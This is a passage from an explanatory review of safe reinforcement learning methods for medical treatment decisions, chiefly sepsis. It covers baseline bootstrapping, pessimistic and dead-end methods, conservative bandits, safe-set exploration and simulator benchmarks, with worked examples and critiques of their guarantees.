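*Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) describes a method, SPIBB, that restricts individual treatments instead of testing a whole policy. If the records show fewer than a set minimum number of uses of a treatment in some state, the new policy must give it there with the same probability as doctors did. The policy assigns all the remaining probability to the treatment with the highest estimated value among those that meet the minimum.

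The invented sepsis patient from the AI Clinician example was in a state with three recorded dose combinations. The last three columns show how often the new policy would give each one, depending on the minimum.

| Dose combination | Times recorded | Estimated worth | Doctors | Minimum of 3 | Minimum of 20 | Minimum of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 46.5 | 82.3% | 0% | 0% | 82.3% |
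| B | 40 | 55.4 | 16.5% | 0% | 98.8% | 16.5% |
| C | 3 | 79.2 | 1.2% | 100% | 1.2% | 1.2% |

With a minimum of 3 records, everyone gets combination C because three patients happened to do well on it. With a minimum of 20, nearly everyone gets B. With a minimum of 50, only A has enough records, so the computer can't shift A's share to another combination and the doctors' policy doesn't change.

A hospital could apply the middle column by letting the doctor choose first. If the doctor picks A or B, the system recommends B. If the doctor picks C, the choice stands, so a doctor with an unusual reason to give C still can.

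Laroche and colleagues proved that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the new policy's value falls short of the baseline's by no more than

$$\zeta = \frac{4V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{2}{N}\ln\frac{2\,|S|\,|A|\,2^{|S|}}{\delta}} \;-\; \hat\Delta$$

Here $N$ is the minimum number of records, $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and treatments, $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible value, and $\hat\Delta$ is the improvement the computer's own model predicts. The proof assumes that the state is Markov and that the baseline policy is known. Like the high-confidence test, the guarantee limits the average loss over patients.

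The formula gives no useful guarantee for sepsis. With 750 states, 25 dose combinations, a discount factor of 0.99, 95% confidence and a minimum of 40 records, the first term is about 2,000 times $V_{\max}$, but no policy can lose more than twice $V_{\max}$. The minimum would have to be roughly 17 billion records to reduce that term to about 5 percentage points of survival. The AI Clinician learned from an average of about 10 records per dose combination in each state.

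Baseline bootstrapping did far better in simulations than the worst case given by its formula. In a task on a grid of 25 squares, Laroche and colleagues repeated the learning on 100,000 random datasets and averaged the worst 1% of results. Ordinary offline learning sometimes produced disastrous policies even from large datasets, because it relied on moves that appeared only once or twice in the data. Baseline bootstrapping's average stayed at or above the baseline, except when the minimum was low and the datasets were very small.

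They also tried a looser variant that can reduce the use of a rarely recorded treatment but never increase it. If all three patients on C had worsened, this variant would stop giving C. It was usually the safer of the two in their tests, but the safety proof does not cover it.

*Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) replaces the fixed minimum with a budget for change in each state:

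$$\sum_a e(s,a)\,\left|\pi(a \mid s) - \pi_b(a \mid s)\right| \le \epsilon$$

where $\pi_b$ is the baseline and $e(s,a)$ is the uncertainty about a treatment's effects. If uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of records, moving 10% of patients from A to C uses nearly three times as much of the budget as moving them from A to B.

### Protecting several goals at once

A policy can match doctors on survival and still do worse in another way. *Multi-Objective SPIBB* (Satija, Pineau and colleagues, 2021) therefore extends the soft version to several rewards. The computer maximizes a weighted sum of them, but in every state the new policy must also look at least as good as the baseline on each reward separately.

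They tested this on 20,954 Boston sepsis patients with the usual states and doses. One reward was +100 for survival and −100 for death. The other subtracted 10 points whenever the policy chose a treatment that appeared fewer than 10 times in that state. The table shows doubly robust estimates.

| Weights given to the computer | Safeguard for each reward | Survival score | Points lost for rare treatments |
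|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' policy | – | 64.8 | 13.6 |
| Survival only | No | 97.7 | 27.6 |
| Survival only | Yes | 66.1 | 13.4 |
| Both equally | No | 87.2 | 2.4 |
| Both equally | Yes | 86.8 | 2.5 |
| Avoiding rare treatments only | No | 58.3 | 0.04 |
| Avoiding rare treatments only | Yes | 76.1 | 0.07 |

The safeguard mattered when the weights ignored one of the two goals, survival or avoiding rare treatments. Without it, the policy weighted only for survival lost twice as many points for rare treatments as doctors did, and the policy weighted only for avoiding rare treatments scored lower on survival than doctors did. When the goals had equal weight, the safeguard made almost no difference.

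The scores are hard to believe, since 97.7 would mean that only about 1% of patients died. The recommendations are more informative. In 722 of the 750 states, doctors' most common choice was no vasopressor. The policy trained on survival alone recommended a vasopressor in 562 of those states, while the safeguarded policy with equal weights did so in 93. But the two policies also had different weights, so the penalty for rare treatments may explain more of the gap than the safeguard does.

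Satija and colleagues also show that deleting rare treatments from the data can backfire. When they removed every treatment with fewer than 100 records in a state, ordinary learning produced a policy with a survival score of 11, compared with 66 for doctors.

Their guarantee comes closer to per-patient safety than the earlier ones because it covers every state. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the loss on each reward is at most $\epsilon V_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ in any state. But patients who share a state can still have very different outcomes, and the permitted loss is large. With a discount factor of 0.99, an $\epsilon$ of 0.01 allows a loss of $V_{\max}$, which is half the difference in value between certain death and certain survival.

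### Pessimism about unfamiliar treatments

Counting records works only if many patients share a state, which they rarely do when a neural network takes each patient's measurements directly as input. Pessimistic methods instead lower the estimated value of treatments that have little support in the records.

Conservative Q-learning is the best-known example. It adds a penalty to the usual training error:

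$$\beta\left[\ln\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)} - Q(s,a_{\text{doctor}})\right]$$

Suppose the network rates the doctor's treatment at 1 and a treatment nobody gave at 3. With $\beta = 1$, the penalty is $\ln(e^1+e^3)-1$, or about 2.1. Lowering the second rating to 1 cuts the penalty to about 0.7. Training therefore lowers high ratings unless the recorded outcomes support them, and this effect is stronger when $\beta$ is larger.

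Killian, Parbhoo and Ghassemi (2023) explain in *Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning* that the aim is an estimate that stays below the policy's true value. Such an estimate protects against overrating untried treatments. It does not show that the policy beats doctors, and it can still be too high if confounding makes a common treatment look better than it is.

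*From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (Wanjari, 2026) applies to Boston sepsis records a form of pessimism that needs less computation. The method measures how far each recorded combination of patient and treatment lies from its 10 nearest neighbours in the data. The 30% with the closest neighbours keep their full reward, and the rest lose more of it the further they are from their neighbours. The mathematical justification assumes a limit on how fast a treatment's value can change between similar cases, but that limit cannot be confirmed from the records.

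| Measure | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with doctors' choices | 68.7% | 64.2% |
| Agreement in the last few steps of a stay | 75.0% | 86.4% |
| Average difference from doctors' vasopressor dose | 0.496 | 0.572 |
| Estimated advantage over doctors' choices | −0.017 | 0.014 |

The penalty moved the policy further from doctors' decisions overall, although the policy agreed with them more often near the end of a stay. Wanjari takes this late agreement as a sign that the policy can detect crises and guide patients to discharge. But the last steps include the care of dying patients, so some of the agreement may come from the policy copying doctors' withdrawal of treatment. The estimated advantage comes from the network's own ratings, and none of these measures shows whether patients would live longer.

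### Avoiding treatments that lead to a dead end

In *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021) object to tying a policy to what doctors did, arguing that recorded practice may itself be poor. They use the records to learn which treatments to avoid rather than which one is best.

"Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments" defines a medical dead end as a state in which the patient will die whatever treatment follows. It proposes that if a treatment leads to a dead end or immediate death with probability $p$, a policy should choose that treatment with probability at most $1-p$. If the risk is 80%, the policy should choose the treatment at most 20% of the time.

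To estimate the risk, the computer learns a value function $Q_D$ with a reward of −1 for death, 0 for everything else, and no discounting. The number $-Q_D(s,a)$ is then the lowest chance of death that the patient could have after treatment $a$, assuming the best possible care from then on. Fatemi and colleagues proved that a policy satisfies the rule if

$$\pi(a \mid s) \le 1 + Q_D(s,a)$$

The proof requires the exact $Q_D$, but a hospital would have only an estimate. The rule also permits avoidable harm. If one treatment has a 20% chance of leading to a dead end and another has none, a policy may still give the risky one to 80% of patients, and 16% of all patients would then reach a dead end.

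Fatemi and colleagues trained the system on sepsis records from Boston and tested it on 2,660 patients who survived and 282 who died. The system also learned a second value function, for recovery, and raised a red flag only when both functions indicated danger. Twenty-four hours before death, it flagged more than 12% of the treatments given to the patients who died, with a false-positive rate of 0.6%. Forty-eight hours before death, it classified 2.7% of those patients as already in a dead end, with a false-positive rate of 0.2%.

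Far more patients survived than died, so even those small error rates could make survivors a large share of the patients flagged. If the 48-hour rates applied to everyone in the test, the system would flag about eight patients who died and five who survived. A hospital that stopped treating the flagged patients could kill people who would have recovered. Fatemi and colleagues warn against this use. They intend the flags to draw doctors' attention to patients in danger.

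The system also rated some treatments as safer than the ones doctors gave. The doctors may have made mistakes, or the ratings may be confounded, since doctors treat the sickest patients most aggressively.

Killian and colleagues argue that the original system can underestimate risk because it uses only average outcomes. Their version estimates the whole range of outcomes and uses the average of the worst ones, such as the worst 10%. It gave warnings 10 hours earlier on average and detected 20% more cases. The average of the worst outcomes can never be higher than the overall average, so the same thresholds will produce at least as many flags. This explains part of the gain, and the extra flags may include more false alarms.

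### Offering doctors several choices

If several doses give nearly the same chance of survival, a doctor can choose among them using facts that the computer lacks, such as a patient's wishes or the risk of side effects. Tang, Modi and colleagues (2020), in *Clinician-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, developed a method that recommends a set of treatments instead of one. The set must satisfy

$$V^{\pi}(s) \ge (1-\zeta)\,V^*(s)$$

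where $V^*(s)$ is the value of the best policy and $V^{\pi}(s)$ is the value if the doctor always picks the worst treatment on offer, now and at every later step.

Suppose a system offered the doctor every treatment whose value would be within 5% of the best if all later choices were perfect. If the doctor picked the worst of these at each of 13 decisions, the final value could fall to 51% of the best ($0.95^{13}$). The method of Tang and colleagues accounts for later choices, narrowing the options so that the total loss stays within 5%.

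The margin is a percentage because a fixed margin is harsher on sick patients. A loss of 5 points may be acceptable when the best possible value is 90, but not when it is 10.

The proof that such sets exist and that the method learns them assumes that rewards are never negative and that patients never return to an earlier state. Sepsis patients do return to earlier states, but Tang and colleagues report that the method converged well in simulations that allowed such returns, and that it found clinically meaningful alternatives in sepsis records. The guarantee is relative to the best policy according to the learned values, so if those values are wrong, every option in a set could be bad.

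A list of acceptable treatments can clash badly with doctors' practice. In *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis*, Liu, Greenstein and colleagues (2021) used 21,189 intensive-care stays to sort the treatments in each state into accepted, rejected and unobserved. Their system rejected any treatment whose estimated value was significantly below that of the best one, which ruled out 69.9% of doctors' actual choices.

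Doctors may make many mistakes, but the same system found no significant difference in value between doctors' policy and giving every patient no vasopressors and the least fluid. Liu and colleagues found a bias against strong treatment, which arises when a state mixes patients in shock with healthier ones who received less treatment and did better. The 69.9% figure comes from the version in which they had already regrouped patients to reduce this bias. The labels account for chance but not for confounding, so a doctor who trusted them could withhold treatment that a patient needs.

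### Proof inside a model

Formal verification is a way to prove that a system meets a stated requirement in every situation a model allows. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) applied it to Choudhary and colleagues' ICU-Sepsis simulator.

Once a policy has fixed the treatment in each state, the simulator gives the exact probability of every next state. The chance of survival from state $s$, written $p(s)$, then satisfies

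$$p(s) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, \pi(s))\,p(s')$$

with $p = 1$ for survival and $p = 0$ for death. The software solves these equations for all states together. It needs no random sample of patients, so the answer has no sampling error. It can also answer narrower questions, such as how often a policy leads to both the maximum fluid dose and the maximum vasopressor dose.

Gross first calculated that the best possible policy would save 87.5% of simulated patients and the worst 63.3%. A neural network trained with a safeguard that replaced every suboptimal dose reached the 87.5% maximum.

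The analysis also found that in 93.4% of states, that policy's most important input was the amount of fluid given in the previous four hours, rather than a sign of how ill the patient was. Gross suspects that the policy learned simply to adjust the last dose. That works in the simulator, where the previous dose and the patient's condition always go together, but it could fail in a hospital where they do not.

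But the simulator's probabilities are estimates, and solving the equations perfectly does not reduce their uncertainty. If 20 of 40 recorded patients improved on a treatment, the model uses 50%, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 65%.

In the model, 63.3% of patients would survive even a policy designed to kill as many as possible. This is partly because the way the simulator handles rare doses protects its patients from reckless dosing, a protection real patients would not have. A failed check is therefore more useful than a passed one, since it can reveal a fault before anyone uses the policy.

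### Does staying close preserve doctors' mistakes?

The main objection to these restrictions is that doctors' practice can be harmful too. For example, before the SMART interruption trial, a policy learned from an HIV clinic that often used treatment breaks could have been "no worse than the baseline" while causing as much disease and death as the clinic's own practice.

The simulations by Laroche and colleagues support the objection. When the baseline was poor, ordinary offline learning performed better than baseline bootstrapping on small datasets and was also safer. Almost any change was an improvement, so staying close to the baseline only delayed improvement.

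The hardest case is a better treatment that doctors rarely use. Suppose combination C is the best of the three in the earlier example. Doctors give it to 1.2% of patients, so nearly everyone would receive a worse treatment while its count rose from 3 to 20. That would take about 1,400 more treatment decisions in that state, more than five times the average number per state that the AI Clinician learned from.

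Staying close to doctors' practice preserves a mistake only where the records cannot show that it is one. If doctors' treatment choices vary enough, the computer can move patients towards the treatment with better results, as it did with combination B. Where those choices do not vary, an unrestricted policy has no better evidence and could add new mistakes as easily as it corrects old ones. A trial of C would settle the question without exposing every patient to it.

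Small improvements can also accumulate. In the driving task, Thomas and colleagues compared a single policy change based on 200 runs with a series of changes over the same number of runs. The single change scored about 0.6, and the series scored between 0.7 and 0.86, because each better policy produced more useful data for the next. In a hospital, making a series of changes requires treating patients with each new policy before the next update.

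This reply is convincing about errors caused by too few records, but not about confounding. Baseline bootstrapping uses only familiar treatments, yet it would raise the share of patients on combination B from 16.5% to 98.8%. If B looked better only because doctors gave it to healthier patients, the method would harm many people while still following its rule.

A stricter limit would protect patients even from confounding. Suppose the doctor chooses every dose first, and the system may overrule that choice with a probability of at most 10% at each decision. Over 13 decisions, up to 75% of patients could still receive at least one changed dose. Lowering the cap to 0.8% per decision would reduce that share to 10%. Even if every changed dose were fatal, each patient's risk of dying because of the system would then be at most 10%, however misleading the records were. That risk is still far too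 high to accept on its own, and at least 90% of patients could not benefit from the system because they would receive only the doctor's doses.

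## Which methods limit harm while a system learns from live patients?

Policies that stay close to doctors' practice may miss the benefits of treatments doctors rarely use. An online system can learn about those treatments by trying them, and researchers have proposed several ways to limit the harm this does. Most of these methods come from outside medicine, and their guarantees differ in whom they protect and when.

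### A price on violations

One common approach sets a limit on average cost and makes the system pay a price, $\lambda$, for each unit of cost. Wang, Kawano and colleagues (2026), in *MedGym*, apply it to simulated sepsis patients built from Boston records. The cost at each decision is the number of danger signs present: high lactate, low oxygen saturation and a very high vasopressor dose. The average must not exceed 0.1 per decision. The system favours treatments with a high value of

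$$\frac{A^r - \lambda A^c}{1+\lambda}$$

where $A^r$ is how much more reward a treatment earns than the current policy does on average in that state, and $A^c$ is how much more cost it adds. After each batch of patients, the price changes according to the average cost $\bar c$ in that batch:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\{0,\; \lambda + 0.05\,(\bar c - 0.1)\}$$

Suppose the average cost is 0.5, five times the limit. The penalty weight on cost then rises by 0.02 per batch. If the weight started at zero and the cost stayed the same, it would take 50 batches to reach 1, when cost counts as much as reward. Each batch has 2,048 decisions, or about 100 patients with 20 decisions each, so the system would have treated about 5,000 patients by then. The cost would probably start to fall sooner, and a larger adjustment would raise the weight faster. But the weight rises only after patients have been in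 danger, so the system can exceed its limit throughout early training.

At each update, constrained policy optimization (CPO) looks for a better policy whose estimated harm is within the limit, instead of gradually adjusting a penalty for harm. The estimate can be wrong because it comes from a limited number of patients. If the first policy is unsafe, patients are at risk until the updates correct it. Both methods also limit only the average harm, so a few patients can bear most of it.

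### Optimism about benefit, pessimism about risk

A more cautious system checks whether a treatment could break the limit before giving it to anyone. It estimates a range of plausible values for each treatment's benefit and another for its risk. It then uses the highest plausible benefit, which favours trying unfamiliar treatments, and the highest plausible risk, which restricts their use.

At the start, the plausible risk of every treatment runs up to 100%, so a system with no other information could not allow any of them. It therefore needs a baseline policy that people already know to be safe, and the baseline's risk has to be below the limit. If the baseline seriously harms a share $b$ of patients, the limit is $d$, and the highest plausible risk of a new treatment is $u$, the system can give the new treatment to a randomly chosen share $p$ of patients, where

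$$p \le \frac{d-b}{u-b}$$

Suppose the limit is 5% and the baseline harms 3% of patients. The table shows how the permitted share grows if no patient is harmed on the new treatment.

| Patients treated without serious harm | Highest plausible risk | Share of patients who may receive the new treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 2% |
| 10 | 26% | 9% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 31% |
| 59 | 5% | 100% |

These figures use the 95% limit for a single check. A system that checks after every patient needs wider ranges for the same reason trials need strict stopping boundaries.

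Before the random draw, each patient's risk is at most 5%, if the 3% baseline risk applies to that patient. If the draw selects a patient for the new treatment, that patient's risk could be anything up to 100%, because the method limits only how often the system tries the new treatment.

The need for a margin below the limit is a problem in sepsis, where the natural baseline is the doctors' policy, under which about a fifth of patients die. If a hospital refuses to accept any possible increase in expected deaths, the limit $d$ equals the baseline risk $b$, and the permitted share is zero until other evidence shows that the new treatment is at least as safe. To start exploring without that evidence, somebody must decide how much extra risk is acceptable.

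### Keeping the total near the baseline

In *Conservative Bandits*, Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016) let a system explore as long as its total reward never falls too far behind the baseline's. A bandit problem is a simple form of reinforcement learning in which the system repeatedly chooses among the same options and sees only the chosen option's result. In medicine, each choice could be one treatment for one new patient.

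If $\mu_0$ is the average reward of the default option and $\mu_{I_s}$ is the average reward of the option chosen for patient $s$, the requirement is

$$\sum_{s=1}^{t} \mu_{I_s} \;\ge\; (1-\alpha)\,\mu_0\,t \qquad \text{for every } t$$

The difference between the two sides is a budget for trying new treatments. Suppose 80% of patients survive on the default treatment and $\alpha$ is 0.05, so the expected survival rate so far must always be at least 76%. Each patient on the default adds 0.04 expected survivors to the budget. If nothing is known about a new treatment, the system must allow for nobody surviving on it, so the first use subtracts 0.76. The system must therefore treat 19 patients with the default before it can try the new treatment once.

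Wu and colleagues' algorithm, Conservative UCB, follows these steps for each patient:

1. Find the option with the highest plausible reward.
2. Calculate the lowest plausible budget if the patient received that option.
3. Use the option if this budget is not negative. Otherwise, use the default.

They proved that, with high probability, the algorithm meets the requirement at every step. They also showed that alternating between exploring and rebuilding the budget loses much less reward than building the whole budget before exploring.

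Their motivating example is a company that wants to experiment with its website without losing more than 10% of its revenue at any time. Extra revenue from one visitor can make up for a loss on another. One patient's survival does not make up for another's death, but the inequality allows that trade. Suppose 80% of patients survive on the default treatment, and the inequality requires at least 760 expected survivors out of 1,000. If the system finds a treatment with 90% survival and gives it to 900 patients, 810 of them are expected to survive. The system could then give the other 100 a treatment that nobody survives and still meet the requirement, even though 80 of them would have been expected to live on the default.

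Conservative UCB would not do this once a treatment's results were clearly bad. But the better the system does for most patients, the more harm the inequality allows it to do to the rest. If the 100 patients share a rare condition, they could bear most of the harm from exploration and get little of the benefit.

The method can also be too cautious. Using Wu and colleagues' simplest margin of error, at 95% confidence, a new treatment that 90 of 100 patients have survived still has a lowest plausible survival rate of 32%. The system would have needed about 1,100 patients on the default to offset those 100 uses, even though the new treatment looks better. A formula designed for yes-or-no outcomes would give a narrower margin, but the problem is general. *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (2020) reports that this kind of algorithm often uses the default for a very long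 time before it explores. An idealized "oracle" version performed almost as well as unrestricted learning, so the delay came mainly from the cautious estimates rather than the requirement itself.

A stricter version in *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) applies the limit to the rewards the system has received, not their expected values. It assumes that the default gives a known, constant reward, which no sepsis treatment does. If the first patient died on the default treatment, there would be no survivors so far, and the system would already have broken the limit.

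### A growing set of allowed doses

Safe-set methods require every single choice to look safe, so good results in some patients cannot pay for dangerous doses in others. They start with a few doses known to be safe and expand outward, usually with the help of a Gaussian process. This is a statistical model that predicts the result of an untried dose from the results of similar doses, together with a measure of uncertainty. If $\mu_t(x)$ is the predicted safety score of dose $x$ after $t$ trials and $\sigma_t(x)$ is the uncertainty, the allowed set is

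$$S_t = \{\,x : \mu_t(x) - \beta\,\sigma_t(x) \ge h\,\}$$

where $h$ is the lowest acceptable score and $\beta$ sets the degree of caution. Each trial reduces the uncertainty about nearby doses, which may bring some of them into the set.

In a simplified example without measurement error, a patient scores 8 for comfort when an electrical stimulator is at strength 1, and the score must not fall below 5. Researchers assume that raising the strength by one unit lowers the score by at most 2 points, so strengths up to 2.5 are safe under that assumption. The system tries 2.5 and measures a score of 7, which extends the safe range to 3.5. At 3.5 the score is 5.5, so the range grows only to 3.75. The steps get smaller as the score approaches 5.

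The method's safety depends on the assumption that the score changes smoothly. If comfort stayed at 8 up to strength 2 and then fell by 10 points per unit, the first step to 2.5 would give a score of 3, and a setting the method had classed as safe would hurt the patient. A Gaussian process makes a similar assumption through its kernel, which specifies how similar the results of two doses should be. The system also cannot reach a better dose beyond a dangerous range, because it would have to pass through that range first.

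Researchers have used these methods on patients with spinal cord injuries. *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (2018) describes StageOpt, an algorithm that chose electrode patterns for spinal cord stimulation to help people with paralysis in all four limbs regain movement. Bad patterns are often painful and can set back rehabilitation. The set of allowed patterns grew during the trials, and the physicians were confident that it had reached its full extent after 300 to 400 trials.

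*Safe Bayesian Optimization for the Control of High-Dimensional Embodied Systems* (2024) describes a later experiment in which researchers looked for stimulation settings that activated one muscle without activating others. They first recorded 132 trials with settings typical of ordinary therapy. The algorithm then chose 441 of the next 504 settings, and a therapist chose the rest. Therapists supervised every trial, and the researchers allowed only electrode arrangements consistent with clinical experience. Each stimulation lasted 0.8 seconds, so the algorithm chose the settings for about six minutes of stimulation in total.

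This method comes closer to per-patient safety than the others because the system can learn about a patient from that patient's own responses. It works in spinal stimulation because the effects appear at once and a bad setting usually does little lasting damage. Running 300 trials on one patient would take 50 days in sepsis, at one decision every four hours, and about four years in HIV, at the HIV simulator's five-day steps. A system for either disease would therefore have to learn from other patients and assume that similar patients respond similarly. In sepsis, fluid can also damage organs days later, so a dose could look safe at the next measurement and still do harm.

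### Judging a policy by its worst outcomes

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average outcome among the share $\alpha$ of patients who do worst under a policy. Killian and colleagues used the same idea to detect dead ends in sepsis records. In an invented example, two policies each treat ten patients, who receive recovery scores from 0 to 100.

| Policy | Scores | Average of all ten | Average of the worst two |
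|---|---|---|---|
| A | One 0, nine 90s | 81 | 45 |
| B | Two 70s, eight 75s | 74 | 70 |

Policy A has the better average, but policy B has the better CVaR at 20%. The general formula is

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(X) = \sup_{\nu}\left\{\nu - \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\nu - X)^+\big]\right\}$$

where $(\nu - X)^+$ is the shortfall of a score below $\nu$, or zero if there is none. For policy A, the best choice of $\nu$ is 90. The average shortfall is then 9, which gives 90 − 9/0.2 = 45.

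Keramati, Tamkin and colleagues (2019), in *Being Optimistic to Be Conservative*, developed a way to find policies with a high CVaR quickly. They argue that someone having a knee replaced will go through it only once or twice, and may care about the range of possible results more than the average over hundreds of operations. Their system estimates the whole distribution of outcomes for each treatment. To encourage exploration, it then moves some probability from the worst outcomes to the best possible one. If $F(x)$ is the estimated probability of an outcome no better than $x$, and the system has tried the treatment $n$ times, it uses

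$$\tilde F(x) = \max\left\{F(x) - \frac{c}{\sqrt n},\; 0\right\}$$

for every $x$ below the best possible outcome, where $c$ is a constant that the designer chooses.

This can expose patients to the outcomes that the final policy should avoid. Suppose policy A is a single treatment that the system has tried 25 times, with $c$ set to 0.5. The adjustment moves 10% of the probability, which is all of the probability at a score of 0, to a score of 100. The average of the worst tenth rises from 0 to 90, and A looks better than B, whose worst patients score 70. If the system already had a reliable estimate of B's results, it would keep choosing A until about 40 patients had received it, and about four of them would have scored 0.

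Keramati and colleagues tested the method in the HIV simulator used by Ernst and colleagues, in a simulator of type 1 diabetes and on a machine-replacement task. It found policies with a good CVaR substantially faster than simpler exploration methods did. Faster learning could expose fewer patients to poor policies, but the researchers distinguish their goal from safe exploration and say the method suits problems where some outcomes are undesirable but not catastrophic. The HIV simulator also doesn't include drug-resistant virus, so the worst simulated outcomes, which the method tries to improve, leave out one of the worst real ones.

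CVaR is less useful when the only outcome measured is survival. If 20% of patients die under one sepsis policy and 15% under another, everyone in the worst tenth dies under both, so CVaR at 10% is identical. CVaR at 40% is better under the second policy, but so is the ordinary death rate. CVaR adds information only when the reward distinguishes between degrees of harm, such as temporary and permanent kidney damage.

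### Choosing when to check again

A patient can be in danger between two decisions even if the measurements look acceptable at both. In *Interaction-Limited Safe Continuous-Time RL for Dynamical Medical Treatment* (June 2026), Wang, Kawano and colleagues let the policy choose both the treatment and the time until the next check, from half an hour to 36 hours. The policy had a fixed number of checks, between 5 and 20, to spread over 96 hours. The safety limit was a lactate level of 8.5 millimoles per litre.

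At each check, the system must leave a margin for what could happen before the next one. If lactate could rise by up to 0.5 per hour, a patient at 5.5 could safely wait six hours for the next check, but a patient at 7.5 could wait only two. Wang and colleagues proved that a large enough margin keeps the patient within the limit for the whole stay with high probability. For a 95% guarantee with eight checks, their theorem requires the condition to hold with about 99.7% probability at each check.

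Their experiments used a simpler, constant margin because one that changed with the waiting time made learning unstable. For example, they trained the system as if the limit were 3.5 or 2.8. The guarantee therefore does not directly apply to the results.

Each policy was trained on a neural-network simulator of one Boston sepsis patient and then tested 500 times. CPO and a related method, PCPO, take the safety limit into account, while TRPO and SAC only maximize reward. The table shows the results with eight checks.

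| Method | Timing of checks | Runs within the limit from hour 20 | Average SOFA score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | Chosen by the policy | 100% | 7.85 |
| CPO | Every 12 hours | 0.6% | 8.15 |
| PCPO | Chosen by the policy | 99.6% | 7.92 |
| PCPO | Every 12 hours | 4.6% | 8.06 |
| TRPO | Chosen by the policy | 3.2% | 8.59 |
| TRPO | Every 12 hours | 0.2% | 8.08 |
| SAC | Chosen by the policy | 25.8% | 8.92 |
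| SAC | Every 12 hours | 0% | 8.25 |

In this simulator, the policy needed both a safety limit and control over timing to keep lactate down. But checking a patient in septic shock every 12 hours is a weak comparison, since intensive-care doctors reassess such patients far more often. Violations in the first 20 hours did not count, so a patient above the limit for that whole time could still count as safe. The limit is also very permissive. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that lactate levels above 4 are associated with significantly higher mortality, and the average level under their safest policy was 6.2.

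The simulator has gaps that matter for sepsis. It tracks oxygen, bilirubin, consciousness, urine and lactate, but not blood pressure, which vasopressors are mainly given to raise. In its basic equations, fluid raises oxygen and lowers lactate, but there is no term for fluid collecting in the lungs. A learned correction could offset this. With 12 checks, the CPO policies used almost no vasopressor. That may be sensible for the simulated patient, but it is little evidence about how to treat someone in shock.

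The safety analysis also covers only the finished policy. CPO trained on 12,000 simulated stays, and Wang and colleagues list safe exploration as future work.

### Limits that fail on new patients

The same group's MedGym benchmark, also from June 2026, tests whether safety carries over from one simulated patient to another. It has a separate simulator for each of 770 Boston sepsis patients, 70 of whom the researchers left out when training shared policies. Each policy had 20 checks over 96 hours. The researchers counted all the time that lactate was above the limit of 4 millimoles per litre, including time between checks.

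The table shows the average hours above the limit for the 70 patients, with checks every 4.8 hours. TRPO and PPO are standard learning methods that avoid large policy changes in one update. The researchers trained each with and without a penalty for violations.

| Policy learned from | TRPO, no price | TRPO, with price | PPO, no price | PPO, with price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The patient's own simulator | 6.5 | 2.4 | 8.6 | 2.2 |
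| Ten similar patients | 7.5 | 8.2 | 10.5 | 10.2 |
| 100 patients | 8.5 | 10.4 | 10.0 | 8.9 |

The penalty cut violations by more than 60% when the system trained on a simulator of the same patient, but it made no consistent difference for policies learned from other patients. A hospital could not use the single-patient policies on a new arrival, because building a patient's simulator required the record of the whole stay.

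Patients also varied widely around these averages. Most stayed below the limit, while a few who started with high lactate accounted for most of the time above it. For the TRPO policy learned from 100 patients with a penalty on violations, time above the limit averaged 10.4 hours, with a standard deviation of 28 hours. Letting the policy choose when to check did not reliably help either. When violations were penalized, it increased the time above the limit for TRPO policies learned from the patient's own simulator or from similar patients.

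Wang and colleagues built a second version for patients with dangerously low blood pressure, using synthetic records, and tested it on ten patients. Policies learned from the whole group with a penalty for violations kept mean arterial pressure at or above 65 mmHg about 53% of the time. Individual policies did so 78% of the time with fixed check times and 96% when they chose the timing. The penalty applied to high pressure, while the reward discouraged low pressure, so the penalty did not directly protect patients from the low pressure they were being treated for.

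Wang and colleagues describe MedGym as a benchmark for comparing algorithms, not a validated copy of real patients, because the records cannot confirm its predictions for treatments a patient did not receive.

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have used any of these online methods to choose treatment for people with sepsis or HIV. A hospital could train a system in a simulator and then use the finished policy without further learning. The system would not experiment on real patients, but researchers would have tested its safety limits only on simulated ones.
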